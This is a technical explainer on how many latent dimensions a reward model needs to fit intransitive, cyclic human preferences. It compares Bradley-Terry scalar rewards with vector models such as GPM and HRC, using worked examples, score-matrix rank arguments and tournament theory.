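# How many latent dimensions a reward model needs to fit intransitive preferences

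## What a reward model learns from pairwise judgements, and why one number cannot fit a cycle

A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to a prompt. Developers train it on pairwise judgements, each of which records which of two responses somebody preferred, and then adjust a language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

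Most reward models give each response a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. But judgements pooled from many people can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. This is an example of a cycle, a set of responses in which people prefer each to the next and the last to the first. Preferences that contain a cycle are called intransitive.

A model can reproduce a cycle if it represents each response as a vector (a list of several numbers) and compares the vectors by a suitable rule. The required length of the list depends on the pattern of preferences.

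### From a judgement to a reward

In the simplest arrangement, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Annotators may also rank a whole set of responses, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A developer can split one person's ranking of four responses into six pairs, but those pairs can never form a cycle because they come from a single ordering. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give two reasons for asking about pairs instead: most people can rank only about five to nine alternatives at a time, and a comparison avoids the arbitrariness of a rating scale. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists human annotators and carefully prompted language models as the usual sources of labels.

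The reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer, called the scalar head. The language model reads the prompt $x$ followed by one response $y$ and computes a vector of features at every token. The scalar head turns the last token's vector into a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. To score the other response, the developer runs the same network again on $x$ and $y'$. Neither run has access to the other response, so comparing the rewards can never produce a cycle of preferences, however good the network is.

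The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two rewards to the judgement. It sets the log-odds that one response beats the other equal to the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The training loss for one judgement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed winner $y^w$ over the loser $y^l$:

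$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.13 if the winner's reward is 2 higher than the loser's, log 2 (about 0.69) if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the loser's reward is 2 higher. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the loss.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call Bradley-Terry the predominant approach and ask what its loss recovers when the data do not follow the model. They prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the extra loss per judgement from predicting with the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the scalar reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the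 proportions in which annotators chose, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, but even that reward may fit poorly.

### Preference scores and cycle sums

The preference score of A against B is the log-odds that A wins for a given prompt:

$$s(A,B) = \log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}.$$

A pair's score is 0 when the judgements split evenly and log 2 when the odds are two to one in favour of the first response. Swapping the two responses flips the sign. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds its vector-based alternative, the General Preference Model (GPM), on the same score. The score matrix is a square table of the scores for all pairs. It is skew-symmetric, meaning the entry in row A, column B is minus the entry in row B, column A. A tournament records the winner of each pair but not the margin.

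Now add up the preference scores around a closed loop of responses. The total is the cycle sum. Under any scalar reward it is zero, because every reward enters once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\big(r_A - r_B\big) + \big(r_B - r_C\big) + \big(r_C - r_A\big) = 0.$$

If any cycle sum is non-zero, therefore, no scalar reward can fit the preference scores exactly, whatever network computes it. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that when the compared pairs link all the responses together, a scalar reward can reproduce the scores exactly if and only if every cycle sum is zero. The reward is then unique up to an added constant.

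If annotators judged every pair of responses to a prompt, checking loops of three is enough to tell whether a single reward per response can fit their preferences. We can set the reward of any response R to 0 and give every other response a reward equal to its preference score against R. If the scores around the loop A, B, R sum to zero, then $s(A,B) = s(A,R) - s(B,R)$, which is the difference between the rewards of A and B. When some pairs are missing, checking loops of three may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues draw a case in which every loop of three is consistent but a loop of six is not.

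### A cycle at odds of two to one

The smallest example has three responses, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use it to show where scalar rewards fail. Its score matrix, with log 2 rounded to 0.693, is:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
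| B | −0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |

The cycle sum is 3 log 2, about 2.08, but a scalar reward requires it to be 0. A scalar reward cannot even get all three winners right. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, if the first response has a higher reward than the second, and the second has a higher reward than the third, then the first must have a higher reward than the third.

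When the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best fit always matches each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. Here each response wins 2/3 of the time against one rival and 1/3 against the other, so all three average 1/2, which equal rewards reproduce.

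The equal-reward model predicts 1/2 for every pair, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A model that predicted the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. The difference, about 0.057 nats per comparison, is the most a model could improve on a coin flip, and the scalar reward achieves none of it because it has learned nothing about this prompt.

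The gap grows quickly with the strength of the cycle. If each response beats the next 55 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.005 nats, and at 90 per cent it is 0.37. Xing derives an approximation for weak preferences, in which the gap for the best scalar fit is one-eighth of the mean square of the cyclic part of the preference scores. For the two-thirds cycle, whose preference scores are entirely cyclic, this gives (log 2)²/8, or 0.060, which is close to the exact figure. At 90 per cent it gives 0.60, too far from the exact 0.37 to be useful.

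Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the right winner, is a more lenient measure. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a strict ranking can get at most two of the three pairs right. The ranking A, B, C does this, missing only C against A, and so do B, C, A and C, A, B, which miss one pair each. The other three rankings reverse the cycle's order and get only one pair right.

Getting two of the three pairs in a cycle right does not bring the loss below that of a three-way tie. Rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for A, B and C get two pairs right, but their loss is 0.0025 nats higher than the tie's. Training pushes the rewards towards the tie, and the tiny differences left at the end determine whether the measured accuracy on this cycle is one-third or two-thirds. An accuracy of 67 per cent on a set of three-response cycles is therefore not evidence that a scalar model has captured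 part of them.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

The two-thirds cycle can appear even when everyone has a complete and consistent ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, which works equally well with three groups of the same size, each sharing one ranking.

| Group | Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
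| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 2 to 1 | C, by 2 to 1 |

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces this observation from Ramon Llull, who argued that voting on transitive preferences can give an intransitive result, through Condorcet, who formalised it as the voting paradox, to Kenneth May, who extended it to probabilistic choices. It matters for reward models because the usual loss has no term for who made each judgement, so the model is fitted to the pooled win probability, the average over annotators. Dong and colleagues let each annotator follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with a private utility for each response, and the pooled preferences can still form a cycle.

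One person can produce the same table if three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity, take the place of the three groups and the person chooses whichever response is better on two of them. Jiang and colleagues make this point about single judges with several criteria, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, likewise explain cycles by different attributes dominating different comparisons. How often real annotators behave this way is an empirical question.

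Only one group disagrees with each majority in the table, so the cycle persists as long as every group is smaller than half the population. If group 1 grows to 60 per cent and the others shrink to 20 per cent each, A beats B with 80 per cent, B beats C with 80 per cent, and A beats C with 60 per cent. The cycle is gone, and the ranking A, B, C matches the majority on every pair, but the cycle sum has risen to 2.37. A scalar reward that fitted the four-to-one odds for A over B and B over C would give odds of sixteen to one for A over C, or 94 per cent, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

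A non-zero cycle sum is thus a weaker condition than a cycle. Without a cycle, some scalar reward can predict the winner of every pair, though it may get the margins wrong, and training may not find that reward. Xing constructs a case with three responses, A, B and C, of true value 2, 1 and 0, where annotators notice some differences more readily than others. In one version, A beats B 60 per cent of the time, A beats C 60 per cent of the time, and B beats C 88 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in each pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's frequent wins over C raise its average win rate to 64 per cent, compared with A's 60. The example also shows that a non-zero cycle sum can come from uneven attention and need not reflect what anyone values.

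Some datasets, however, rule out intransitive preferences by construction. In one such case, the winning response comes from one source and the losing response, independently, from another, as when a developer pairs the output of a "good" generator with that of a "bad" one. Pukdee and colleagues show that a scalar reward always fits such data exactly. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the good source and its probability under the bad one. A vector model of any size therefore cannot fit the data better.

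### Three quantities that share the name "dimension"

Papers on reward models use the word "dimension" for three different things, and a claim about one of them often fails for the others.

Feature width is the number of features that the language model passes to the reward head. Dong and colleagues write the reward as $r(x,y) = g(\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ produces the features and the head $g$ turns them into a single score for each response. Width affects which responses can receive different rewards, but it cannot produce a cycle, because the differences between these scores always sum to zero around a loop.

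A reward model with several heads also cannot fit a cycle if the developer sums their outputs. *ENCORE* (2025) describes reward models with a separate head for each of several safety rules and a last layer that combines the ratings with fixed weights. The total is still one number per response, and would be even if the weights varied with the prompt or the response. Suppose each group in the voting table is a head that gives 3 points to the group's first choice, 2 to its second and 1 to its third. A, B and C then tie at 6 points. If each head instead votes on each pair, the cycle returns. To keep the cycle, a model has to compare the responses before it combines the heads' outputs into a total.

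The embedding dimension is the number of coordinates a preference model gives each response before comparing responses. A developer sets it when training a vector model such as GPM. It can be much smaller than the feature width, since a head can take thousands of features and return two coordinates.

Rank is a property of the preferences, not the network. It is the usual linear-algebra rank of the score matrix, meaning its number of independent dimensions. Jiang and colleagues recall that a skew-symmetric matrix always has even rank, and show that the rank is two for any scalar reward that is not constant. The model gives each response only one number, but the score $r_A - r_B$ equals $r_A \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot r_B$, so a column of ones supplies the second dimension.

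The two-thirds cycle also has rank two, because its table has three rows, isn't all zeros, and must have even rank. Rank alone therefore can't distinguish a ranking from a cycle. The difference is whether one coordinate can stay the same for every response. Zhang and colleagues show that GPM with two coordinates reduces to Bradley-Terry when one of them is constant. If both can vary, the model can fit the cycle.

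To fit a set of preferences exactly, a reward model needs an embedding dimension equal to the rank of the score matrix. This rank is two for any cycle of three responses and never exceeds the number of responses. Predicting only the winner of each pair can take fewer dimensions. For real data, the number of dimensions worth using also depends on how much of the apparent cyclic pattern is noise, and a scalar reward is enough for some datasets.

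## Building a preference model from vectors

A network can fit cyclic preferences by processing both responses in one pass and outputting a preference between them. GPM instead turns each response into a vector, then compares the vectors. This takes far less compute when there are many responses, but the number of coordinates in each vector limits which patterns of preference the model can fit.

### Reading both responses in one pass

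A pair-input model takes the prompt and both responses as one text and outputs one preference score. Zhang and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, the developer joins the three texts with separator tokens and trains a classifier on the features of the last token. In the second, which Munos and colleagues used for summaries, the developer uses a template to prompt a language model to output 1 or 2 depending on which summary is better. The model's raw output for one chosen token is the preference score.

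The network computes a separate score for every pair, so the scores of A against B and B against C do not constrain the score of A against C. The score matrix can have any rank, and the developer does not have to choose an embedding dimension. However, the network must run once for each pair, and K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing every pair takes 10 runs for 5 responses and 4,950 for 100, while a model that processes each response once needs 5 and 100 runs.

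The score can also depend on the order of the responses. In most language models, a token's features depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the features of the second response can reflect the first, but not the reverse. Swapping the responses therefore might not flip the sign of the score. Developers shuffle the order at random during training, but Zhang and colleagues say the outputs remain highly asymmetric, though they give no measurements.

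Running the model on both orders of a pair and taking half the difference between the two log-odds removes the asymmetry. Suppose the model gives the first response log-odds of 0.9 over the second when A is first, and 0.3 when B is first. Half the difference is 0.3 in favour of A. Using both orders doubles the number of runs, to 9,900 for 100 responses.

### How GPM scores a pair

Like a scalar reward model, GPM takes the prompt and one response as input and computes features at the last token. It replaces the scalar head with a linear layer that outputs 2k numbers, the coordinates of the response's vector. The model then divides the vector by its length, so every response's vector has length 1.

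The coordinates come in k pairs, called blocks. In block number $l$, response A has the coordinates $(a_l^A, b_l^A)$, which we can draw as a point in a plane. To compare two responses, GPM uses a fixed matrix $R$ that has k copies of the same two-by-two matrix along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else:

$$R_l = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each copy turns the point in its block anticlockwise by 90 degrees, from $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. The score of A against B is the inner product of A's rotated vector with B's unrotated one:

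$$s(A,B) = (R\,v_A)\cdot v_B = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \big(a_l^A\, b_l^B - b_l^A\, a_l^B\big).$$

Swapping A and B flips the sign for any vectors, so the order of the responses cannot affect which one is preferred. The developer also loses nothing by fixing the matrix in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that every matrix that flips the sign in this way and preserves the length of vectors equals $R$ after a change of coordinates, and the linear layer can learn that change.

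Published formulas differ in sign. The one above follows Zhang and colleagues' definition of the score and the code released with *GPM Gemma 2B*, a trained GPM. Their theorem on what GPM can represent instead uses $v_A^\top R\, v_B$, which has the opposite sign, as does *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). Either version works if training and scoring use the same one. Training with one and scoring with the other reverses every prediction, so a model with 90 per cent accuracy appears to have 10 per cent.

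Under the definition's sign convention, each block adds to the score the product of the two vectors' lengths in that block and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. In a model with one block, A beats B when B lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise of A. For fixed lengths, the score is highest at 90 degrees, and it is zero when the vectors point in the same or opposite directions. Turning every vector in a block by the same angle changes no score, so a single coordinate has no meaning on its own.

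GPM also learns how much each block should count for a given prompt. Another layer takes the features of the prompt alone and returns k non-negative scales $\lambda_l(x)$, one per block, which are the same for every response to that prompt. With the scales, the score and the win probability are:

$$s(A,B) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_l^A\, b_l^B - b_l^A\, a_l^B\big), \qquad P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(A,B)\big).$$

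Zhang and colleagues intend the scales to weight aspects such as helpfulness and creativity differently from prompt to prompt. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with this score in place of the difference between rewards, so it needs only the usual pairwise judgements as labels.

GPM runs the language model once for each of the K responses. The number of pairs to compare still grows with the square of K, but each comparison takes a few multiplications.

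This comparison is older than reward models. Chen and Joachims introduced the blade-chest model in 2016 to predict the results of games and other pairwise contests. Each player has two vectors, a blade for attack and a chest for defence. In the inner-product version, A's score against B is the inner product of A's blade with B's chest, minus that of B's blade with A's chest. If the first coordinates of all the blocks form the blade and the second coordinates form the chest, this is the GPM score with every scale equal to 1. Umer and colleagues trace the idea further back, to generalisations of expected utility theory that allow cycles.

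### The two-thirds cycle in two coordinates

One block is enough for three responses that each beat the next with probability 2/3. Place their vectors 120 degrees apart:

| Response | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

Before scaling, A's score against B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, the sine of 120 degrees. B against C and C against A give the same score, because each step is also 120 degrees anticlockwise. Multiplying the scores by 0.80 gives the target of log 2, or 0.693, so the model predicts a probability of 2/3 for all three pairs.

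Zhang and colleagues call the layer that produces the scales an eigenvalue scale gate, because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix come in pairs $\pm i\lambda$. However, the scale is not an eigenvalue of the score matrix. In this example, the scale is 0.80, while the score matrix has eigenvalues $\pm 1.20i$.

Without the scale, the model could not fit this cycle in two coordinates. Three unit vectors in a plane give three equal positive scores only when they are 120 degrees apart. Each score is then 0.866, which without scaling gives a win probability of 70.4 per cent instead of the required 66.7 per cent.

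Strong preferences suffer more. The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1, and the rotation doesn't change their length, so no unscaled score can exceed 1 for any number of blocks. The highest possible win probability is then

$$\sigma(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} = 0.731.$$

If annotators prefer A to B 95 per cent of the time, the preference score is 2.94. An unscaled model can predict at most 73.1 per cent, which adds 0.165 nats to its loss for each comparison of that pair.

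That cap follows from the formula for the win probability, but the trained models have a higher one. In their training loss, Zhang and colleagues divide the score by a temperature of 0.1 before applying the logistic function, so an unscaled score of 1 means log-odds of 10 and a win probability of 99.995 per cent. Dividing a score from such a model by 0.1 gives the log-odds, and the scale that fits the two-thirds cycle becomes 0.080. The model still needs a scale, because without one, two coordinates would give the even cycle a win probability of 99.98 per cent.

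Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without the scale, without the unit-length constraint, and without either. None of the four combinations was best at every embedding dimension.

### Bradley-Terry as a special case

Suppose we drop the unit-length constraint, set the scale to 1 and give each response the vector $(r, 1)$, where $r$ is its scalar reward. The score is then $r_A - r_B$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The responses lie on a horizontal line above the origin, with higher rewards further clockwise. Seen from the origin, they span less than 180 degrees, so they cannot surround it as the three vectors of the cycle do.

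Published tables usually list Bradley-Terry as dimension 1 because the network outputs one number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, which introduces the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), calls it a rank-1 GPM. But the Bradley-Terry score matrix can reach rank two, so the models listed at dimensions 1 and 2 have the same maximum rank.

The unit-length constraint makes these two models more similar but breaks their exact equivalence. The vector $(r, 1)$ has length $\sqrt{r^2+1}$, which varies with the reward, and dividing by this length leaves only the vector's angle. A GPM with two coordinates therefore has one free number per response, just like Bradley-Terry, but the number is a position on a circle instead of a line.

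If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Bradley-Terry gives preference scores of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. A GPM with two coordinates that places the responses 0.1 radians apart and uses a scale of 10 gives 0.998, 0.998 and 1.987. Smaller angles and a larger scale bring the scores closer to Bradley-Terry's, but they never match exactly, because the sine of twice an angle is less than twice the sine of the angle.

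When no two of three responses are tied, the law of sines implies that a model with two-dimensional unit vectors and one scale can fit the three preference scores exactly if and only if the largest score, ignoring signs, is smaller than the sum of the other two. That is, the scores must form the sides of a triangle. Under a scalar reward, the largest score equals the sum of the other two, so the model can approach the scores but not fit them exactly.

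Some cycles fail the condition by a wide margin. If A beats B 95 per cent of the time, B beats C 73 per cent and C beats A 73 per cent, the scores are about 3, 1 and 1. The score matrix has rank two, so two-dimensional vectors could fit it if their lengths were unrestricted, but they cannot come close to all three scores if they must have unit length.

We can give every vector length 1 by adding a spare block. We first shrink all the vectors by the same factor until each is shorter than 1. We then set each vector's third coordinate to the number that brings its length up to 1, and its fourth to zero. The extra block adds nothing to any score because every response has a zero in the fourth coordinate, and increasing the first block's scale makes up for the shrinking. A unit-length GPM can therefore need two more coordinates than the rank of the score matrix.

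### Adding a scalar reward to the vectors

HRC adds a scalar reward to the GPM score:

$$s(A,B) = \underbrace{r_A - r_B}_{\text{scalar reward}} + \underbrace{\sum_{l} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_l^A\, b_l^B - b_l^A\, a_l^B\big)}_{\text{GPM term}}.$$

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, has the same form. Elo, the chess rating system, predicts a result from the difference between two players' ratings. The multidimensional version also gives each player a short vector, and adds a skew-symmetric comparison of the two vectors to the rating difference. HRC computes both parts from the text of the responses.

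Three heads share one language model. One outputs the reward, which HRC clips to a fixed range from −δ to δ to keep training stable. Another outputs the vector, which again has unit length. The third, the gate, takes the prompt as input and sets the scale of each block. HRC's published formula multiplies each block by the square of the gate's output, so its gate outputs are not comparable with GPM's. The developer chooses two fixed weights that set the balance between the scalar reward and the GPM term.

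The division of labour rests on a theorem by Balduzzi and colleagues from 2019. Any skew-symmetric score splits in exactly one way into a difference of rewards and a remainder that averages to zero for every response. The reward in this split is the response's average score against all the responses. We can work it out for the earlier voting example with groups of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. To one decimal place:

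| Pair | Preference score | Reward difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B against C | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C against A | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

The rewards rank A above B above C, and the remainder is a cycle with equal strength on each pair. Three vectors 120 degrees apart with a scale of 0.91 reproduce this cycle.

Training won't necessarily produce this split, because the loss depends only on the sum of the two parts. With equal rewards, the GPM term could fit the same three preference scores by itself, using a scale of 1.40 and angles of about 82 degrees between A and B and between B and C. The vectors would have to average to zero for the GPM term to contain only the cyclic remainder. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports that they average about (0.13, −0.51) in a trained HRC with one block, and acknowledges that the GPM term may capture part of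 the ranking. The size of the GPM term in a trained HRC therefore does not measure how cyclic the preferences are.

HRC adds the scalar reward to handle a dominant response, one that beats every other response in the set. GPM with a single block cannot represent both a dominant response and a cycle, because the members of the cycle surround the origin, while all the responses that a given response beats lie on one side of a line through the origin. HRC can instead give the dominant response a higher reward. Clipping limits this fix, because two rewards can differ by at most 2δ, and a strong enough GPM term can outweigh that difference. Clipping also gives the same reward to any two responses whose unclipped rewards both exceed δ.

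HRC's dimension is larger than its labels indicate. The "2+1" version has dimension four when written as a GPM, although *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* counts it as three. The network outputs three numbers per response, a reward $r$ and one block of two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. The corresponding GPM vector is $(r, 1, a, b)$, where the constant takes up a coordinate even though the network does not learn it. The reward difference can contribute a rank of two and the block another two, so the score matrix can reach rank four.

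| Model | Published label | Numbers output per response | Free numbers after the unit-length constraint | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPM, one block | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPM, two blocks | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| HRC, one block | 2+1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| HRC, two blocks | 4+1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Pair-input model | none | none, since it scores pairs | none | no limit |

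If HRC 2+1 outperforms a GPM with two coordinates, the cause may be the separate reward or the higher rank. The GPM with the same rank as 2+1 has four coordinates, and the one with the same rank as 4+1 has six. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained GPMs with only two and four coordinates, so its 4+1 results can't be compared with a GPM of equal rank. Even at equal rank, the models differ in flexibility. A GPM with four coordinates has three free numbers per response, while HRC 2+1 has two, one of which can only order responses transitively.

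## Working out the smallest dimension for a given pattern of preferences

The smallest embedding dimension that lets a model reproduce every win probability is the rank of the score matrix. If the model only has to predict the winner of each comparison, the margins can take any size, so the dimension can drop to the smallest rank of any score matrix with the same winners, which is often much smaller.

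### Rankings whose probabilities do not fit a scalar reward

Suppose annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the better response wins 2/3 of the time in every pair. These preferences contain no cycle, so any scalar reward with the same ranking predicts all six winners. But reward differences can't reproduce the win rates, because A beats B and D equally often, while a reward that ranks B above D must put A further ahead of D than of B. When the six pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A a 59 per cent chance against B and a 74 per cent chance against D. Its loss is 0.009 nats per comparison above the minimum, about a sixth of the gap for the two-thirds cycle.

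For four responses, one number shows whether two dimensions can reproduce the scores:

$$Q = s(A,B)\,s(C,D) + s(A,C)\,s(D,B) + s(A,D)\,s(B,C).$$

The score matrix has rank at most two if Q is zero, and rank four otherwise. Q is the matrix's Pfaffian, so Q² is its determinant. Every scalar reward gives Q = 0. In the ranking above, every score is log 2 in favour of the better response, so Q is (log 2)² × (1 − 1 + 1), or 0.48, and the rank is four. For eight responses ranked in the same way, the score matrix has rank eight.

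Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, study this gap between transitive and additive preferences in games. Elo, like Bradley-Terry, assumes that strengths are additive, and they prove that it fails to extract the transitive component of some elementary transitive games. Their alternative rating system predicts the results of real games significantly better. A vector model can therefore achieve a lower loss than a scalar reward even when the preferences contain no cycle.

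The rank also depends on the link function, the formula that turns a score into a win probability. Suppose the win probability is 1/2 plus the difference in rewards, instead of the logistic function of that difference, and that A, B, C and D have rewards of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0. Each response then beats the one ranked just below it 65 per cent of the time and the one two places below it 80 per cent of the time, and A beats D 95 per cent of the time. One number per response fits all of these rates under the linear link, but under the logistic link Q is 0.28 and the rank is four. The link doesn't affect the rank with three responses, which is always two unless every pair is tied. Nor does it affect the dimension needed to predict only which response wins each pair, because any sensible link gives the response with the positive score more than half the wins.

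Q is almost never exactly zero when calculated from measured proportions, so fitting the preference probabilities among four responses will nearly always seem to require four dimensions. Fitting only which response wins each pair is more informative when working out the dimension by hand.

### Which winners fit in two dimensions

Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) show in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that two dimensions can represent a tournament if and only if it is locally transitive. A tournament is locally transitive if, for every response, there is no cycle among the responses it beats and none among the responses that beat it. The tournament as a whole can still contain cycles.

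A pattern of preferences fits in two dimensions unless it contains four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth either beats all three or loses to all three. With one block, each step of the three-cycle turns anticlockwise by less than 180 degrees, and the three steps return to the start, so they add up to exactly 360 degrees. The vectors therefore leave no gap of 180 degrees or more, so no half-plane contains all three. The responses that a fourth response D beats lie in one half-plane and those that beat D lie in the opposite one, so D can neither beat all three nor lose to all three.

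The formula for Q gives the same answer. If A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, the three products in Q have the same sign. They therefore cannot cancel, so the rank is four whatever the margins.

Four responses form six pairs, so there are 64 ways to assign winners, and 16 of them contain the obstacle. The table shows the maximum number of pairs that each kind of model can get right.

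| Pattern | Number of the 64 | Scalar reward | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 24 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cycle through all four responses | 24 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Three-cycle and a response that beats it | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Three-cycle and a response that loses to it | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

When three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, a two-dimensional model can do no better than a scalar reward, which ranks the fourth response first and gets one pair in the cycle wrong. A longer cycle does not by itself require more dimensions, because two dimensions can represent a cycle of any length if the preferences between the other pairs also fit.

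Local transitivity is also enough. To see why, note that multiplying a response's vector by −1 reverses all its results and leaves the others alone. We can therefore reverse all the results of any responses we like without changing the dimension a tournament needs. Rajkumar and colleagues show that a tournament is locally transitive exactly when some set of such reversals turns it into a ranking. Their proof leads to a quick test:

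1. Pick any response R, and put the responses that R beats in one group and all the others, including R, in a second group.
2. Reverse every result between the two groups.
3. Count each response's wins. If no two responses have the same number, the results now form a ranking, and two dimensions are enough for the original tournament. Otherwise it needs at least four.

Take a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, with A also beating C and B beating D. If R is A, the groups are {B, C} and {A, D}. After the reversals, the ranking is D, B, C, A. Give these responses rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, write each as a vector (r, 1), and multiply the vectors of B and C by −1:

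| Response | Vector | Scores against the responses it beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2 against B, 1 against C |
| B | (−2, −1) | 1 against C, 1 against D |
| C | (−1, −1) | 2 against D |
| D | (3, 1) | 3 against A |

All six winners are correct. Dividing each vector by its length changes the margins but not the winners, so GPM's unit-length constraint doesn't limit which patterns of winners the model can fit.

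In a locally transitive tournament, it is also easy to find the ranking that gets the most pairs right, which is the best a scalar reward could do. This problem is NP-hard for tournaments in general, so no known method is fast for large sets. For locally transitive ones, Rajkumar and colleagues prove that quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, gives a ranking that becomes optimal after its first response is moved to the end some number of times. In the example, sorting around A gives D, A, B, C, which gets four pairs right. Moving D to the end gives A, B, C, D, which gets five.

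Rajkumar and colleagues also tested 114 real tournaments of 5 to 23 items, drawn from preferences for election candidates, sushi and cars, among other things. Of these, 76 were locally transitive. These include any plain rankings, which a scalar reward could fit, but the researchers do not report how many there were. The other 38 need at least four dimensions. For those with at most nine items, the upper bound they calculated was always four or six. None of the items were language model responses, so the proportions may be different for those.

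### A cycle and a dominant response in four dimensions

With a second block, the obstacle disappears. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* gives a construction that uses the first block for the cycle and the second for the dominant response:

| Response | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 0.866) | (1, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.866) | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

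A, B and C have the same coordinates in the second block, so that block adds nothing to the scores between them. The first block gives each a score of 0.866 against the next. D is at the origin of the first block, so its score against each of the three comes only from the second block and equals 1.

The construction can also match probabilities under the unit-length constraint. A, B and C each have length √2, so we divide them by √2, which gives scores of 0.433 around the cycle and 0.707 for D against each member. If we scale the first block by 1.60 and the second by 3.11, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 2/3 of the time, and D beats each of them 90 per cent of the time.

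The same four dimensions can fit any number of cycles ranked one above another. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, D, E and F form another, and every response in the first cycle beats every response in the second. Both cycles can use the same three angles in the first block. In the second block, each response has the vector (r, 1), where r is the same for all members of a cycle and much larger for the higher-ranked cycle. The second block then determines every preference between the cycles, and the first block determines those within each cycle.

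### Whether a dominant response needs a separate reward

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses this obstacle to argue for HRC's separate reward. According to the first part of its Theorem 4.7, GPM can represent a cycle together with a dominant response if and only if it has more than one block, which agrees with the geometry above. According to the second part, for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle that GPM cannot represent together with a dominant response.

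The proof of the second part doesn't establish this. It places the members of the cycle at evenly spaced angles and gives each member the same two coordinates in every block. The dominant response's score against a member is then a sine wave in the member's angle. The score averages zero over the cycle, so it cannot be positive against every member. This rules out a dominant response only for that choice of vectors, and a model can use others. One block can reproduce all the scores in this cycle if we lengthen its vectors to make up for the missing copies. A second block can then hold the dominant response, as in the paper's construction for the first part.

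Adding a response that beats every response in a set requires at most two more dimensions. If vectors in 2k dimensions fit the original scores, we can add a two-dimensional block in which every original response has coordinates (1, 0) and the new response has (0, −1). The new response has zeros in all the old blocks. The original scores do not change, and the new response beats every original one.

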